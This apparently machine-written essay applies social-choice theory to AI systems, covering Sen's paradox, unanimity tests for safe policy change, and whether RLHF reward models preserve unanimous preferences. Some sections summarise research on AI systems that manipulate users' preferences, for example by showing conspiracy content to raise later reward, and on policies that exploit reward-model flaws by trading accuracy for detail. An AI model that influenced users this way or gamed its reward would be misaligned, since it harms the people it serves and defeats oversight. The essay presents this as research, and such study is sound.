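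Sen objected that Gibbard's solution always sacrifices people's preferences about their own lives to their preferences about other people's lives. Chang answers that Prude and Lewd set those priorities themselves. Sen also pointed out that Lewd can't make sure Prude reads the book. An assistant that controls both people's screens could check this, which would make the deal easier to enforce but more intrusive.

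Sen's best objection is that Lewd and Prude might not want to trade. Lewd might enjoy seeing Prude read the book and still think that his reading is none of her business. Chang replies that Lewd then doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. By 1992 Sen accepted that people should generally be able to exchange such rights, but he still doubted that people who mind their own business would seek the exchange.

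Lewd's score of 3 for "Prude reads it" may therefore record only what she would enjoy, and it isn't consent. If an assistant finds that Ana and Ben would each prefer that they both get essays, it should offer them that option. Until they accept, it should give them both their novels.

### Taking private choices off the list

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights shouldn't be part of a group's ranking. People exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes some features of the world, and the group ranks only the options that remain. In the example, Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it. Only one outcome is left, so no cycle is possible. Both would still prefer another outcome, but that doesn't authorise the planner to impose it.

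This reply is the easiest to build into an AI system because it requires nothing new from the reward functions. Designers exclude every policy that changes Ana's reading without her permission, then apply the unanimity test to the rest.

Deciding which preferences to exclude is hard. Ana's music affects Ben too if he can hear it. Chang discusses a similar problem with the public display of pornography. Some people object because they don't want to see it themselves, and others because they think nobody should look at it. Only the first objection concerns the objector's own life. In a shared house, most of what the system does affects everyone, so if the designers define private choices broadly, few decisions will remain for the group. Nozick allowed that no decisions might remain.

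### Leaving some preferences out

Another approach changes the reward functions before applying the test. Prude's score starts at 3 and falls by 1 if he reads the book and by 2 if Lewd does. Lewd's score starts at 1 and rises by 1 if she reads it and by 2 if Prude does.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences about what other people should get. He argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences. If we remove the part of each score that depends on the other person's reading, the table becomes:

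| Who reads the book? | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 1 |
| Prude | 2 | 1 |
| Lewd | 3 | 2 |

Both scores are now higher when Lewd reads the book than when Prude does, so the unanimous verdict has reversed and now matches what each would choose for themselves.

To do this, a system needs reward functions that separate preferences about oneself from preferences about others. Removing everything that depends on another person's behaviour would be too crude, because it would discard preferences that people hold for personal reasons. Chen objects to Ben's smoking because of asthma, for example, and Ana has a personal reason for wanting Ben to wear headphones. Chen's choices don't show whether the objection is personal, since someone who merely disapproved of smoking would object just as often.

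Dworkin defended the filter on grounds of equality, because if external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on how much other people like them. For example, Ben's comfort would count once in his own return and again in Ana's if she is fond of him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out Ana's fondness fails to count her preferences fully. Chang accepts Dworkin's filter for preferences about other people's lives, but not for moral views about how to live one's own. Dworkin would have excluded those too. Chang argues that a planner would then have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and might even have a reason to discourage it.

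Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that excludes only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Under this filter, Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm doesn't count, so her scores become 1, 1 and 2. She no longer scores "Prude" above "Lewd", and the unanimity disappears even if Prude's scores stay the same.

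But suppose Lewd wants Prude to read the book because she thinks it would do him good. Her original scores could be the same, and the filter would leave them unchanged, so the cycle would return. A system that uses Harsanyi's filter therefore needs information about people's motives as well as whom their preferences concern. Harsanyi later endorsed excluding all external preferences, which would remove Lewd's preference about Prude's reading whatever her motive.

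Sen's own proposal is a "conditional" Pareto principle, which applies only to the preferences that people want the group to count. Lewd could admit that she would enjoy watching Prude read the book, but ask the planner to consider only her preference about her own reading. That would break the cycle even if Prude made no such request.

An assistant could follow this principle by asking Ana whether her views about Ben's reading should affect what he sees. It wouldn't have to judge her motives, but it couldn't infer the answer from a reward function that records only what she likes. If both Ana and Ben insisted that their views should count, the conflict would remain.

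### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

A rule that uses such filters isn't welfarist in the economists' sense, because it considers what people's preferences are about as well as how fully an outcome satisfies them. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that every rule of this kind must sometimes rank one option above another that everyone prefers. The proof is short:

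1. If a rule depends on something besides individual utilities, there are two options, A and B, that give everyone the same utility although the rule scores A higher.
2. Add a little of some good that everyone wants to B. Everyone now prefers B to A.
3. If the rule is continuous, a small enough addition changes B's score by less than the original gap. A still scores higher, which violates the Pareto principle.

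Suppose two household policies each give Ana, Ben and Chen a return of 3, but one involves lying to the neighbours, who never find out and are no worse off. A rule that adds up the housemates' returns and subtracts 0.5 for the lie scores the honest policy at 9 and the dishonest one at 8.5. Now suppose the dishonest policy also earns each housemate an extra 0.1. Its score rises to 8.8, so the rule still selects the honest policy, although all three housemates prefer the dishonest one.

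Kaplow and Shavell regard this as a serious problem for anyone who gives weight to fairness, since that person must sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. They would count all preferences, including malicious ones. But the theorem shows only that the two commitments conflict, and someone who is sure that the lie matters can give up the Pareto principle instead.

An example from Sen supports that choice. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both societies, a welfarist must say the societies are equally good, which is hard to believe.

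Kaplow and Shavell's second step gives both people a small bonus in the society with torture, so that even the victim prefers it to the society with the tax. Anyone who still ranks the tax higher is overruling the person they want to protect. The lie is a better case against the Pareto principle, because the neighbours can't waive their claim to the truth if they don't know about the lie.

Chang would give up continuity instead. He proposes ranking options by fairness except where everyone prefers otherwise. In the household example, the honest policy ranks higher when the returns are equal, but the dishonest one ranks higher as soon as everyone gains anything from it.

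Chang also shows how his rule would protect Prude. Suppose Lewd wants Prude to be poor, and the planner has to decide about the book and divide some money between them. The fairest option is for Lewd to read the book and for the two to share the money equally. Both prefer that Prude read it, so the planner has Prude read it instead but still divides the money equally. A planner who added up all their preferences might give Lewd most of the money to satisfy her malice.

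Kaplow and Shavell think it odd that a difference of a penny or two could change the basis of a decision. Chang replies that a policy under which someone loses a penny is different in kind from one under which everybody gains. That is a good answer if we know people's utilities exactly. But an AI system has only estimates, and a tiny error in Prude's return could determine whether the system ignores Lewd's malice or acts on it. Designers could require everyone's gain to exceed a safety margin, but the rule would then sometimes reject smaller gains for everyone.

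Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) questioned whether the theorem holds in general without strong assumptions, including independence. Chang's rule violates independence, because its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that their critics still concede that any particular society with a non-welfarist principle may face the conflict.

### How often would this happen?

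Sen's cycle arises only because Prude and Lewd both care more about the other's reading than about their own. If Prude lost 2 points by reading the book himself and only 1 if Lewd read it, he would rather she read it, and the two would no longer agree that he should be the one to read it. Few people care that much about what a housemate reads, though religion and politics can provoke stronger feelings.

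In *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, Green (2019) examines when these two ideals agree. Green reads Mill as allowing a group to do what its members all want, as long as it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Ana could then paint her room blue even if Ben disapproved, but a unanimity rule would let Ben veto it.

Green proved that Mill's criterion and the Pareto criterion coincide under certain conditions. People must care only about their own and others' interests, and their trade-offs between some individuals' interests must not depend on how others are doing. Some technical conditions must also hold. Finally, nobody may oppose a change that leaves their own interests unharmed and that everyone else accepts. Prude violates this last condition if his interests concern only his own reading, and so does Ben when he objects to the blue walls. The result is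 reassuring about people who don't meddle, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

Chang points out that one fair-minded person is enough to prevent a conflict between unanimity and fairness, so such conflicts may also be rare. If Ana dislikes the lie to the neighbours by more than 0.1, the dishonest policy no longer has unanimous support. But this works only if her reward function includes that dislike. Dworkin's filter would remove it because it concerns how other people are treated, so the filter that solves the problem of the book could leave the dishonest policy with unanimous support.

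On the republican view of the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this view faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that assuming people don't have the preferences that cause it doesn't easily solve the problem. If Ana can choose her own reading only because Ben happens not to mind, her freedom depends on Ben. For the reading assistant, that favours a fixed rule that Ben's preferences can't change what Ana sees unless she has agreed.

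## Acting only on unanimous improvements over a default policy

If an assistant can't change what Ana reads without her agreement, she has a veto over one small part of what it does. A cautious designer could give everyone a veto over everything the system does. The system would then keep its default policy unless a new policy was at least as good for each person. To follow this rule, the designers have to know how a new policy would turn out for everyone before anyone has lived under it.

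### Finding a safe change in old records

Experimenting on the housemates would defeat the purpose, so the evidence has to come from records of the current policy. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, developed a method for this situation. It starts from a log of what the current policy, π_b, did and what followed, with a separate reward for each objective k. A new policy π is acceptable only if

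P( Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(π_b) > −ζ for every k | data ) > 1 − δ

The precision error ζ is the size of loss that the designers are willing to ignore. The confidence setting δ is the risk they accept that at least one objective falls by that much or more. With ζ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, they must be more than 95 per cent sure that no objective falls by 0.1 or more. Lowering either number protects people better but leaves fewer policies to choose from. The method then looks for the acceptable policy with the largest weighted sum. If the designers choose bad weights, they may miss a better policy, but they are unlikely to make any objective much worse.

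In practice, the method imposes two conditions in every state. First, the new policy may depart from the old one only where the records are good enough. The algorithm multiplies each change in an action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and the total must not exceed a limit ε. Second, in a model estimated from the records, the change must not lower the value of any objective in that state. This second condition is stricter than the original goal, since it could rule out a plan that leaves Ana slightly worse off on weekdays but more than makes up for it at weekends.

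Satija and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective loses more than ε · v_max / (1 − γ) in any state, where v_max is the highest value an objective can have. This guarantee can be weak. With the discount factor γ of 0.99 used in their experiments, even an ε of 0.01 allows a loss as large as v_max, so the evidence that the method is safe comes mainly from the experiments.

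In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid quickly while avoiding pits. The researchers set δ at 0.1 and tried 100 random grids, using between 10 and 2,000 recorded journeys. With suitable settings, the method made an objective worse in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. Maximising the weighted sum often failed, regardless of the amount of data.

The researchers also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had rarely given to similar patients.

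| Policy | Weights | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum alone | survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Weighted sum with the safety conditions | survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum alone | equal | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted sum with the safety conditions | equal | 86.8 | 2.5 |

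The scores are estimates, since nobody treated a patient with the new policies, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use. The survival score of 97.7 is especially suspect. The researchers sorted patients into 750 conditions, and in 722 of them doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy that maximised survival alone recommended the drugs in 562 of those 722.

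When all the weight was on survival, the safety conditions removed almost all of the gain. But the policy in the last row also passes the test, and it does better than the policy in the third row on both objectives. The survival-only search had stayed close to the doctors' practice and missed it. One passing policy may therefore be much worse than another.

### Choosing among thousands of candidates

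When designers test thousands of policies on the same records, some harmful ones will look safe by luck. To guard against this, designers could choose a policy using half the data and test it on the other half, or apply a much stricter standard to every candidate. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, found that both methods often miss good policies when effects are small and the data are noisy.

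The method, safe noisy policy learning, first shortlists candidate policies, adding random noise to each one's score so that no single record has much influence on which policies make the shortlist. This lets the designers test the shortlist on the whole dataset with only a modest correction. If no policy passes, they keep the baseline.

Cho and colleagues tried SNPL on 2,949 ways for a technology company to decide which users should get text messages. The new policy could not reduce the share of users who stayed, and it could raise costs by at most 50 per cent. With about 12,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99 per cent of runs, compared with at most 34 per cent for the other methods. But in simulations where effects were easier to detect, the stricter standard found a policy in 54 to 63 per cent of runs, compared with about 20 per cent for SNPL.

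The company's limits applied to averages across users, so a policy could pass even if the messages annoyed some users enough to make them leave. To protect each user, the designers would have to estimate the policy's effect on every individual, and they rarely have enough data for that.

### Small losses that add up

A system that keeps improving itself has to run the test many times. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. A new version replaces the old one only if it raises the average score by some margin and no task category's score falls more than a tolerance η below a reference level. The arithmetic would be the same if the scores belonged to people instead of task categories.

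If the reference is the latest accepted version, each change can lower a category's return by η, so k changes can lower it by kη. In the house example, with a tolerance of 0.1, ten changes could each take 0.1 from Ana and give more to Ben and Chen. Every change would pass, and Ana's return would fall from 2 to 1. She would get the same return under π3, which she could have blocked if the designers had proposed it in one step.

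If the reference is the starting version, the losses can't build up like this. Hamm and Zhang proved that if no estimate is off by more than ε̄, no category falls more than η + 2ε̄ below its starting level, however many changes the system accepts. A stricter rule compares each category with the best level it has reached, which also stops the system from taking back most of what someone has gained since the start.

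In simulations with 300 proposed changes, the researchers counted a category as lost if it fell more than 0.2 below its starting level. When changes that helped some categories often hurt others, losses occurred in 20 to 58 per cent of runs that used the latest version as the reference, and in under 1 per cent of runs that used either of the other references.

They also ran the loop with a real language model. Of 100 proposed rewrites, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than 0.05. Without a check on individual categories, 13 of 30 runs had a loss in some category at some point, but all had recovered by the end. Checking only the final version would have missed every loss, and later recovery doesn't undo the harm to people who have already spent a winter in a cold house. None of the 15 runs that used the latest version as the reference had a loss in any category, but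 they accepted only about four changes each, so losses had little chance to build up.

The risk of error can also accumulate. If each of ten separate tests has a 10 per cent chance of letting a harmful change through, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is 65 per cent.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks. When the categories conflicted strongly, using the starting version gave up 0.13 to 0.20 of the average gain available from accepting any change that raised the average. A fixed score can also become outdated. If heating prices double and π0 now gives everyone only 1.5, a rule that requires the old level of 2 will block a change to 1.8 that everyone wants. The designers should hold the starting policy fixed rather than its old score, and re-estimate what that policy would deliver now.

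### When the system changes the people it serves

All these methods assume that people's reward functions stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines their reward function, R_θ. The system's actions affect the person's next state of mind.

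In the main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he strongly objects to the conspiracy content and gives it a reward of −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then gives it +100. If the system adds up the rewards he gives at each moment, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so its total is positive by the third step. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period pursue a similar objective.

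Carroll and colleagues propose that a policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have:

E_π[ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≥ E_inaction[ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] for every reachable θ

Each reward function scores the whole course of events, including times when the person would have different views. So the original user can object to what he would enjoy after becoming a believer. Among the policies that meet the unanimity condition, which Carroll and colleagues call "unambiguous desirability", the system picks one that is Pareto optimal across the versions of the person.

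They compared this objective with seven others. The table shows what each does in the conspiracy example and in one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the second, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | Shows the conspiracy theories? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's current one | yes | no |
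| Final | the one the person ends up with | yes | yes |
| Initial | the one the person started with | no | yes |
| Natural shifts | the ones the person would have had without the system | no | yes |
| Constrained real-time | the current one, but the system must not alter how it develops | no | no |
| Myopic | the current one, looking one step ahead | no | yes |
| Privileged | one that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
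| Unambiguous desirability | all the reachable ones | no | no |

These answers assume that the user starts as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, a system using his initial reward function would keep him one.

A system optimising the real-time objective can even choose an action that every version of a person opposes. Suppose doing nothing earns 5 under a person's first reward function and influencing them earns 0. Under the second, doing nothing earns 25 and influencing them earns 20. Doing nothing earns 5 more under both. But influence moves the person to the second reward function, where even the worse action earns 20, so a system that maximises the sum of real-time rewards keeps influencing them. Carroll and colleagues would respect the agreement between the two versions. To overrule it, the designers would have to show that 20 under one reward function is better for the person than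 5 under the other.

### Why the criterion so often permits only inaction

Across five examples, only unambiguous desirability and the constrained real-time objective avoided every policy that Carroll and colleagues marked as undesirable, mostly by changing nothing. Unambiguous desirability permits only inaction in three of the examples, and in a fourth it has a recommender keep showing ordinary news, the default.

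One of the three examples is an AI personal trainer. A tired user doesn't want the trainer to nudge him into exercising, but he is glad of the nudge once he has more energy. This has the same mathematical structure as the conspiracy example, so the criterion forbids both kinds of influence, although many people would welcome the trainer. To tell them apart, designers need information that isn't in the reward functions, such as whether the influence deceives the user or whether he asked for it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how the system may change them. A tired user could then object to each session and still approve of having a trainer.

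The fifth example shows that the criterion doesn't rule out every questionable influence. In it, an assistant can persuade a man to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration. The criterion selects a moderate version of this influence, which Carroll and colleagues found hard to judge.

The criterion works better when every possible version of a person dislikes the current situation. For example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, though the criterion doesn't determine which.

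A more basic problem is that the criterion gives a veto to people who need never exist. Suppose the system could offer the sceptical user a good course on how to check sources. He would like it, but the believer he might have become would hate it, so the criterion forbids the course. Yet he will become a believer only if the system makes him one. It's hard to see why that merely possible believer should have a veto over the actual user's education.

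### What counts as doing nothing

Satija and colleagues compare a new policy with the one already in use, while Carroll and colleagues compare it with a world in which the system takes no action. The two defaults can give opposite results. Suppose the housemates have relied on the system for so long that switching it off would leave each of them with a return of 0.5. π3 gives Ana only 1, so she can veto it if the default is π0. If the default is switching the system off, π3 is better for everyone and passes. As people depend more on a system, inaction leaves them worse off, so worse policies can count as improvements over it.

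Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as inaction. A news feed has to show something, and whatever it shows may influence the reader. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of default in the news example is somewhat arbitrary. They think designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hard to define.

Unanimity raises the same difficulty in politics. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a voting rule imposes two kinds of cost. People suffer external costs when others make decisions against their interests. These fall as the required majority grows and disappear under unanimity, because anyone can refuse. But reaching agreement takes time and bargaining, and this second cost rises steeply near unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock therefore favoured unanimity for choosing a constitution and accepted smaller majorities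 for many everyday decisions.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that unanimity favours the status quo. It protects people from changes they oppose, but not from existing conditions they want to change. When Ana blocks π3, the unanimity rule causes Ben and Chen to miss out on gains, just as a rule that allowed π3 would have caused Ana's loss.

Suppose each of three housemates is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, Ana gets the result she wants 75 per cent of the time. Under unanimity she gets it 62.5 per cent of the time, because she can block every proposal she opposes, but the proposals she supports pass only a quarter of the time.

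Rae's calculation treats missing a gain and suffering a loss as equally bad. That is reasonable for menus and heating schedules, but a veto makes more sense when a change could do serious or irreversible harm and the default is tolerable. If the default is doing the harm, as when the current heating makes Chen ill, a veto lets the people who are comfortable block a change.

### Holding out and bluffing

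Anyone with a veto can also use it to bargain. Chen, who gains least from π2, could refuse it until Ana agreed to share her gains, even though Chen prefers π2 to π0. Some sharing may be fair, but in a large group many people can make such demands, and together they may ask for more than the change is worth.

When a system learns what people want from their behaviour, they can mislead it to get a better result for themselves. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. A person can gain by acting in ways that exaggerate their likes or dislikes, and the researchers found an efficient algorithm for finding the best deception. They also apply a theorem of Allan Gibbard, by which the only rules that never reward deception let one person decide, limit the possible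 results to two, or choose at random between rules of these kinds.

The best lie may depend on who else is involved. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) computed one person's best behaviour alongside two different partners. Honesty was best with the first partner, but the person did better by misleading the robot with the second.

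The unanimity test removes one reason to lie, because it ignores how strongly people feel. But people can still lie about which policy they prefer. Suppose the household system adopts the policy with the largest sum among those everyone prefers to π0. If everyone is honest, that is π2. Chen prefers π1, so Chen pretends π2 is worse than π0, and only π1 passes. Ana expects this and pretends π1 is worse than π0. Then neither policy passes, and everyone stays at 2 when they could all have had 3.

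With only one proposal, nobody has a reason to lie, because a false answer can only lead to the result they like less. But whoever chooses the proposal has a lot of power. If the designers put forward only π2, Chen will honestly say yes, and the group will never consider π1.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest another safeguard, which is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the person making them. To convince the system that the food under π2 is unbearable, Chen would have to go without it for weeks. For a simple vote with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that making people live with their own choices cut the share of preferences that create an incentive to deceive from a third to a ninth. This is a good reason to prefer observed behaviour to questionnaires, though it works only if the person would lose more by lying than they hope to gain.

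### A hundred people

The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows. Suppose a policy gives each person a 99 per cent chance of not losing by it, and their results are independent. The chance that nobody loses is 0.99ⁿ:

| People | Chance that nobody loses |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

To be 95 per cent sure that a new policy leaves none of 100 people worse off than the default policy, the designers would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of this for each person.

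In practice, people's outcomes are seldom independent. If all 100 people gain or lose together, the chance that nobody loses is 99 per cent. If the policy always harms exactly one person, chosen at random, each person still has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding harm, but somebody is certain to lose. All 100 might accept that gamble in advance, so it also matters whether the designers apply the rule to people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or to the actual results (ex post).

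Statistical uncertainty is a smaller obstacle. Satija and colleagues found that their margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. With a simple bound of this kind and 90 per cent confidence, checking 100 reward functions requires a margin about 1.6 times as wide as checking one. When a change is blocked in a large group, the reason is usually real conflict between people, which more data won't remove.

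### All but one

Requiring 99 votes out of 100 instead of unanimity would stop one person from blocking everything, but it can approve a series of changes that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose 100 people vote to take £100 from one of them and give each of the others £1, with the remaining £1 lost in the process. Everyone but the victim gains, so the proposal passes with 99 votes. If they do this to each person in turn, everyone loses £100 once and gains £1 in each of the other 99 rounds, so all of them end up £1 poorer. If no money were lost in the transfers, they would end up where they started and could repeat the same series of votes.

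Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that the problem can arise even when nobody objects. He considers a principle under which an option is better if all but one person prefer it and the remaining person doesn't prefer the alternative. That person may be unable to compare the two options, or may not exist in one of them. In this example with three possible people, a dash means the person doesn't exist.

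| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | – |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | – | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | – | 4 | 2 |

Two people prefer A to B, and the third can't compare them. The same is true of B and C, and so on down the table. But two people also prefer F to A, so the ranking goes in a circle. Sakamoto proved that such circles can arise for a group of any size.

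Designers could avoid this by deciding how good or bad it is for a person not to exist, but any figure they choose will be controversial. Sakamoto showed that without such a figure, a ranking that treats people alike and doesn't compare their welfare must give everyone a kind of veto. If one person can't compare two outcomes, that is sometimes enough to block what everyone else wants. This matters for AI systems that affect who is born, and for those whose users can't always say which of two options they prefer.

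Cycles are less of a danger when everyone can rank all the options. No one's own ranking contains a cycle, so each person must object to at least one step of any group cycle. If each step has only one objector, a cycle among 100 people needs at least 100 steps. A 100-member council choosing among a dozen policies can therefore require 99 votes for each change without risking a cycle, but a system that keeps generating new policies could still cycle.

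A fixed reference helps here too. Suppose at least 99 people must be no worse off than they were at the start. The first transfer of £100 still passes, but the second fails because it would leave two people below their starting point. The first victim still loses £100, which only a full veto or compensation would have prevented.

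## Whether trained reward models preserve unanimous preferences

The unanimity test needs a separate reward function for each person, but developers of language models usually fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the system to produce responses that score highly under that model. This procedure does not check for unanimity, so whether the system follows a preference that everyone shares depends on the mathematics of fitting the reward model.

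### Pooling everyone's comparisons

Each comparison has a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers look for the reward function r with the smallest Bradley-Terry loss:

L(r) = Σ log( 1 + exp( r(rejected) − r(chosen) ) )

The sum includes every comparison by every person. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if r scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. The loss doesn't depend on who made each choice, so disagreement between people has the same effect as one person choosing inconsistently.

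Suppose the reward model can give each response any score, and people compare every pair of responses equally often. As Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) recall in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, the model then ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks them by how many comparisons they win. When the loss is minimized, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Responses with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so they also have more actual wins.

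This ranking, like the Borda count over policies, never reverses a unanimous preference, because an option that everyone prefers to another always wins more comparisons than the other does.

In the example of the housemates' garden plans, voting on two plans at a time led to plan d although all three people preferred c. If we pool their 18 comparisons instead, c has 6 wins, b has 5, a has 4 and d has 3. The rewards with the smallest loss are about 0.53 for c, 0.17 for b, −0.17 for a and −0.53 for d. The reward model therefore ranks c first and keeps it above d, but it loses the information that everybody agreed, because these rewards imply that a person would choose c over d only about 74 per cent of the time.

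### When the reward depends on features

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates the reward from features of the text instead of giving each response its own separate score. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features. They assumed that each person's preferences also follow a linear reward, with that person's own weights.

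They proved that the fitted reward can then rank one response above another that everyone prefers to it. Apart from degenerate cases, this applies to every strictly convex loss function, and to every convex one that never falls as errors grow. These include the Bradley-Terry loss and two common alternatives, the exponential and hinge losses.

We can adapt their construction to two features, detail and accuracy, measured relative to an ordinary reply. Three quarters of people score a reply by adding the two together. The other quarter want short replies and don't care about accuracy, so they score a reply as the negative of its detail. People compare only replies 1, 2 and 3.

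| Reply | Detail | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (nobody compared it) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.76 |

The majority and the minority rank the first three replies in opposite orders. The loss is smallest when the rewards for these three are evenly spaced. Their detail scores are evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so the best linear reward is 0.76 times the detail score, with no weight on accuracy. Reply 4 is shorter and more accurate than reply 3, and everyone prefers it, but it gets a lower reward.

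Ge and colleagues made the violation appear in the training data too, by adding a nearly identical copy of each of the three options. Suppose the copy of reply 3 has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more accuracy. Everyone prefers the copy and says so. But the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds only about 0.004 to the loss, compared with a tie. To rank them correctly, the model would have to give accuracy more than half as much weight as detail, and it would then fit the disputed comparisons worse. Those comparisons involve much larger differences, so they determine the weights.

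Reversing the order of two nearly identical replies does little harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous when a system is trained on the reward. Adding one unit of detail while losing two units of accuracy raises the reward by 0.76 and lowers each person's own score by 1. A system that searches for high rewards could make this change many times.

### One person, three options

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy use a smaller example to show that the cause is a limit on how well the reward can fit all the comparisons at once. Only one person makes the choices, so nobody disagrees, but the reward's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

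For example, suppose the person's own weights are 0.5 and 1, and the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The person scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so chooses a over b, a over c, and c over b.

| Weights of the fitted reward | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 1.32 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
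| (0.45, 0.89), the person's own weights rescaled | 0.45 | 0 | 0.004 | 1.68 |

The weights with the smallest loss are very close to those in the first row, and they rank b above c. The two comparisons with a involve gaps of about 1, so putting nearly all the weight on the first feature reduces the loss a lot. The comparison between b and c adds about 0.69 to the loss whichever of the two the model ranks higher.

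Without the length limit, the model could scale up the person's own weights until it fitted all three comparisons almost perfectly. When several people disagree, the same trade-off between comparisons arises without an explicit limit. If some choose a over b and others choose b over a, a large reward gap between the two increases the loss for one of the groups, so disagreement keeps the weights small.

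### Rules that use majorities

Keeping only the majority's side of each disputed comparison might help, since these comparisons cause the problem, but it does not guarantee that unanimous preferences are preserved. Ge and colleagues found that a loss of this kind reproduces the majority's ranking whenever some linear reward can produce it. They also proved that every rule that looks only at which option each majority prefers will sometimes violate unanimity. Such a rule treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a unanimous one, so if no linear reward fits all the majorities and the rule has to overturn one, it could overturn a unanimous one.

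The proposed rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it puts the option with the highest possible Copeland score first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options that a majority ranks below it. At least one suitable ranking always exists, because each person's own ranking qualifies.

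A computer can apply the rule efficiently, using only the majorities and the unanimous preferences. But it does so by working through a list of options and solving a series of small optimisation problems, whereas developers train reward models by gradually reducing a loss. The guarantee also covers only the options on the list, so in the example with four replies, it wouldn't protect reply 4 unless somebody had included it.

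### Larger models and richer features

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that even more flexible reward functions, such as polynomials of any fixed degree, can fail to preserve unanimous preferences, even with two features and three people. In their construction, two people care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. The options lie along parallel lines, and on each line a one-unit increase in the first feature comes with a two-unit decrease in the second.

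On such a line, the sum of the two features falls as the first one rises. A reward equal to minus the sum therefore rises with the first feature, which suits the majority. The researchers place the lines so that no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well. The best-fitting reward is then lower for an option that is better on both features, and adding a final pair of nearly identical options produces a violation of unanimity.

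They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer whose width is fixed and at least two, if the parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

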